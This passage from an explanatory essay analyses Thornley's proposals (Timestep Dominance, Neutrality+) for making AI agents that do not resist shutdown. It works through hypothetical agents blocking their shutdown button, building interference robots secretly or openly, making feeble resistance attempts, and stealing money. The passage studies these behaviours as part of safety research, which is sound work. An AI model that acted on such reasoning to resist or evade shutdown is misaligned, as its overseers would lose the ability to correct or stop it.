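Thornley expects managing the news to cause little trouble in practice, mainly because the agent has to commit before the news arrives. In the illustration, once the agent knows that circumstances are good, a long run is worth 10 whether or not it blocks the button. Blocking then brings no gain at either length, so the agent prefers not to block if blocking uses any resources. It could interfere only by setting something up in advance, such as the robot, and that takes resources.

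If the agent builds a robot, it will do so in the cheapest way. Thornley supposes that building one openly costs 50 cents less than building it in secret, but leads to immediate shutdown 99% of the time, compared with 1% for building it in secret. Timestep Dominance makes the agent prefer to build the robot openly, so the operators will nearly always shut the agent down.

He also expects the agent's commitments to be mostly harmless, because it gains more by shutting itself down after bad news than by resisting shutdown after good news. The illustration shows why:

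| What the agent arranges | Chance of a long run | Average if long | Average if short | How often the operators get what they chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 6 | 1 | 100% |
| Block the button in good circumstances | 75% | 7.33 | 1 | 75% |
| Press the button in bad circumstances | 25% | 10 | 1 | 75% |
| Both | 50% | 10 | 1 | 50% |

The agent already raises the value of its long runs to 10 by pressing the button whenever circumstances are bad, so it gains nothing more by also blocking the button when circumstances are good. If each attempt fails one time in a hundred, blocking raises the average slightly, from 9.84 to 9.92, but a small loss of value from blocking would cancel that gain. The operators would then have an agent that often shuts itself down when they want it to keep working. Such an agent is less useful, but far less dangerous than one that refuses to shut down.

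In the comments on *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, Wentworth proposed that he and Petersen work out what an agent using DSM would do if it had opportunities like these and could commit to taking them. In the illustration, the answer depends on whether interfering makes the outcome any worse for the agent. Suppose it doesn't, and the agent has just learned that circumstances are bad. The agent has no preference between pressing the button and not pressing it, since a long run is now worth 2 and a short run 1 either way. But at the start, every plan that left the button alone in bad circumstances was dominated, so DSM requires the agent to press it. The agent doesn't need a robot to hold it to its plan, because its choice rule already does. If pressing would make the outcome any worse at that point, the agent strictly prefers not to press, and DSM never makes it act against a strict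 preference.

This limits how resolute the agent can safely be. Thornley relies on resolute choice to answer money pumps, but an agent that stuck to its plan even against a strict preference could manage the news just by deciding to, and his point about the downside of commitments would no longer apply. So the proposal needs agents that are resolute enough to refuse the overpriced cottage, but not so resolute that they carry out a plan to block the button when they strictly prefer not to.

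The agent's change of mind after the news also violates independence. Before the toss, it may prefer a plan that includes resisting shutdown, but once it knows the result, it prefers not to resist. Thornley notes that there are money pumps against agents that violate independence, and that an agent might modify its preferences to protect itself. It could then prefer resisting even after the news, without filling any gap between trajectories of different lengths. He answers that such modifications would also be difficult and use up resources, that the agent would make them in the way that used the fewest resources, and that this way would probably be easy to notice.

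### When surviving is evidence

Even without a prior commitment, an agent may resist shutdown if it would learn something about itself by surviving. Thornley credits Christian Tarsney and Ryan Greenblatt with suggesting cases like this. Suppose an agent that allows shutdown makes 1 paperclip in a one-step run and 3 in a two-step run. If it resists, it makes none in a one-step run but expects to make 10 in a two-step run, so neither option dominates. It expects 10 because resisting successfully would show that it is powerful.

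Thornley replies that surviving after a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power. If the agent puts hardly any resources into resisting, it might expect 11 paperclips in a two-step run and still none in a one-step run. It then prefers the feeble attempt to the serious one, and the feeble attempt raises its chance of a second step only from 10% to 10.01%. He adds that surviving without resisting would also be good news, because it would suggest that people are willing to let the agent carry on. He thinks this news would usually matter more than evidence of power, because he expects agents to be less certain about people's willingness than about their own power.

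### Neutrality+

Timestep Dominance often doesn't settle which of two options to choose. In a 2024 exchange in *All of EJT's Comments + Replies*, a critic told Thornley (EJT) that such cases would be typical and that almost every way of deciding them would be catastrophic. Thornley agreed that there would be many such pairs, but replied that he needed Timestep Dominance only to rule out resistance to shutdown. He had already said on Wentworth's post that designers would need further principles, and that he was still working out which ones.

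Thornley arrived at the principle of *Neutrality+* in 2025. It applies to any two lotteries, X and Y, that give positive probability to the same finite set of trajectory lengths. For each length *i*, let *u*ᵢ(X) be the expected utility of X given that length. If the sum of *u*ᵢ(X) over all lengths is greater than the sum of *u*ᵢ(Y), the agent always chooses X over Y. In effect, the agent maximises expected utility as though it couldn't affect how long it will run.

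These sums are meaningful only if utilities at different lengths have a common scale. To set this scale for an agent that makes money, designers could train it to be indifferent between two gambles, each with an even chance of a short run or a long run. In the first gamble, the agent earns $1 only if the run is short. In the second, it earns $1 only if the run is long. A dollar then adds the same utility at both lengths. Thornley calls this method the "Ramsey Yardstick".

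He derives Neutrality+ from Timestep Dominance, which itself follows from the extension of POST to lotteries and the agent's refusal to pay for better odds between things it would choose between at random. The proof also uses the Ramsey Yardstick and three further conditions:

- Among lotteries of any single length, the agent's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, including completeness.
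- The agent's preferences are transitive.
- If two lotteries give the same chances of each length, the agent is indifferent between them if and only if it is still indifferent after each is mixed in the same proportion with the same third lottery.

To illustrate how the proof works, suppose interference lowers the payoff by 0.1 at each length, so it gives 9.9 in long runs and 0.9 in short ones, while leaving the button alone gives 6 in long runs and 1 in short ones.

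1. By Timestep Dominance, the agent prefers interfering to a lottery that gives even chances of a long run worth 9.8 and a short run worth 0.9.
2. Now move 2 units from the long run to the short one, making them worth 7.8 and 2.9. Since a unit counts the same at both lengths and the two lengths are equally likely, the agent is indifferent between this lottery and the one before.
3. The new lottery is better than leaving the button alone at both lengths, so by Timestep Dominance the agent prefers it.
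4. By transitivity, the agent prefers interfering to leaving the button alone.

The argument would be the same even if interference made a long run much more likely, because Timestep Dominance ignores the probability of each length at steps 1 and 3. With more than two lengths, the mixing condition lets the agent shift utility between two of them at a time.

The sums are 10.8 for interfering and 7 for leaving the button alone. Under Neutrality+, the agent interferes unless the costs at the two lengths add up to at least 4. In Thornley's coin example, it builds the robot if the price is below about 42 cents. Between about 42 and 83 cents, neither option timestep-dominates the other, but Neutrality+ makes the agent refuse to build. Above about 83 cents, Timestep Dominance alone makes it refuse. Thornley replies that people can try to keep the price of such commitments high.

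Neutrality+ also makes the agent choose the feeble attempt at resistance over allowing shutdown, since 0 + 11 is more than 1 + 3. That is harmless only if such attempts have almost no chance of success.

### A completion chosen by the designers

Timestep Dominance alone leaves many lotteries unranked, even when they have the same possible lengths. Neutrality+ completes this part of the agent's preferences by fixing how much loss at one length the agent will accept for a gain at another.

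Neutrality+ removes one way the agent's history could affect its choices. Under Timestep Dominance alone, Global-DSM could make the agent refuse a newly discovered lottery because it couldn't rank that lottery against the one it held. With Neutrality+ it can rank the two, so its choice depends on their results at each length. The designers settle these trade-offs in advance, which is safer than letting them depend on which offers the agent happens to receive.

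But filling the gaps can also require the agent to interfere. The commenter who listed the four cases complained that Thornley's approach permitted an agent to refuse Wentworth's trade but didn't require it to. With Neutrality+, the agent must refuse if the trade requires a large enough sacrifice, and must accept if the sacrifice is small enough.

The fixed scale resembles the weights the buyer uses for quiet and company, but she averages each score over everything that might happen, so an unlikely home has little effect on her choice. Neutrality+ gives a trajectory length the same weight however unlikely the agent's action makes it. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn $1 legally or steal $2, and will earn another $100 if it keeps running. Early shutdown is 99% likely if it steals and 1% likely if it works legally. The agent steals, because that gives it $1 more at each length.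 Thornley accepts that such agents will be reckless, but since they still allow shutdown, he thinks people can retrain them to care about not stealing.

Designers can adjust the scale so that the agent acts as though some lengths were less likely than others. But they have to choose these weights beforehand, and the weights don't change when the agent's actions change the real chances of each length.

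Neutrality+ keeps the gaps between different lengths, but whether it avoids trammelling depends on how trammelling is defined. If the agent spends resources in advance on a device that will press the button in bad circumstances, turning bad long runs into short ones, then by Wentworth's test it reveals a preference between them. Yet the agent would still choose at random between one of those long runs and a short run if both lengths were certain.

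### Does the gap have to be exact?

The same commenter also worried that an agent would have to refuse even a tiny sacrifice at one trajectory length for a huge gain at another. People don't seem to behave like this. The commenter was virtually certain that someone who appears unable to rank A against B, and has an even chance of each, would accept a dollar less with B in return for a billion dollars more with A. The commenter thought a mathematical proof might guarantee that an agent refuses such trades, but that training never would, because the refusal has to be exact and training gives only approximate results.

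This objection is stronger against the early version of the proposal than against the 2025 version. Under Timestep Dominance alone, the agent may accept or refuse the billion dollars, so the operators have to hope that it refuses similar offers to interfere with its button. Under Neutrality+, it takes the money, as a person would, and the protection comes from the resources that interference uses up and the need to commit in advance.

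The agent must still refuse to give up anything for a better chance of a longer run, and training may not make it refuse every time. Suppose it follows Neutrality+ except for a slight bias, so that making a longer run certain instead of impossible is worth 0.03 units to it. In Thornley's earlier example, the agent loses 1 unit at each length by blocking the button, and blocking raises the chance of a second step by 80 percentage points. The bias makes that increase worth only 0.024 units, so the agent leaves the button alone. But if it lost only 0.01 units at each length, or 0.02 in total, it would block. A small bias therefore matters most when the agent loses little by interfering, which is also where the premise about these losses is weakest.

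Thornley's definition of preference makes POST easier to satisfy than the commenter assumed. In Thornley's 2025 paper, an agent lacks a preference between two options if it chooses between them at random, even at uneven odds. An agent that picked the longer run nine times out of ten would still satisfy POST. But it might also be willing to give up a little for a longer run. Thornley thinks it would be strange for an agent to leave a choice to chance one day and give something up to bias the result the next, and, as with the coffee cups, he expects training to discourage this. The agent therefore needs to be precise in refusing such trades rather than in the odds of its random choices.

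Experiments could show how closely trained agents meet this requirement. The experiment on simple agents that Thornley cites tested whether training could make them choose at random between different lengths. To test whether the gaps would also survive repeated commitments or bets, researchers could let an agent set up its interference before it learns whether circumstances are good, and then vary the price of interfering. An agent that follows Neutrality+ should stop paying at a price the researchers can calculate in advance, while one with a hidden preference for longer runs would keep paying above that price whenever the interference made a longer run more likely.
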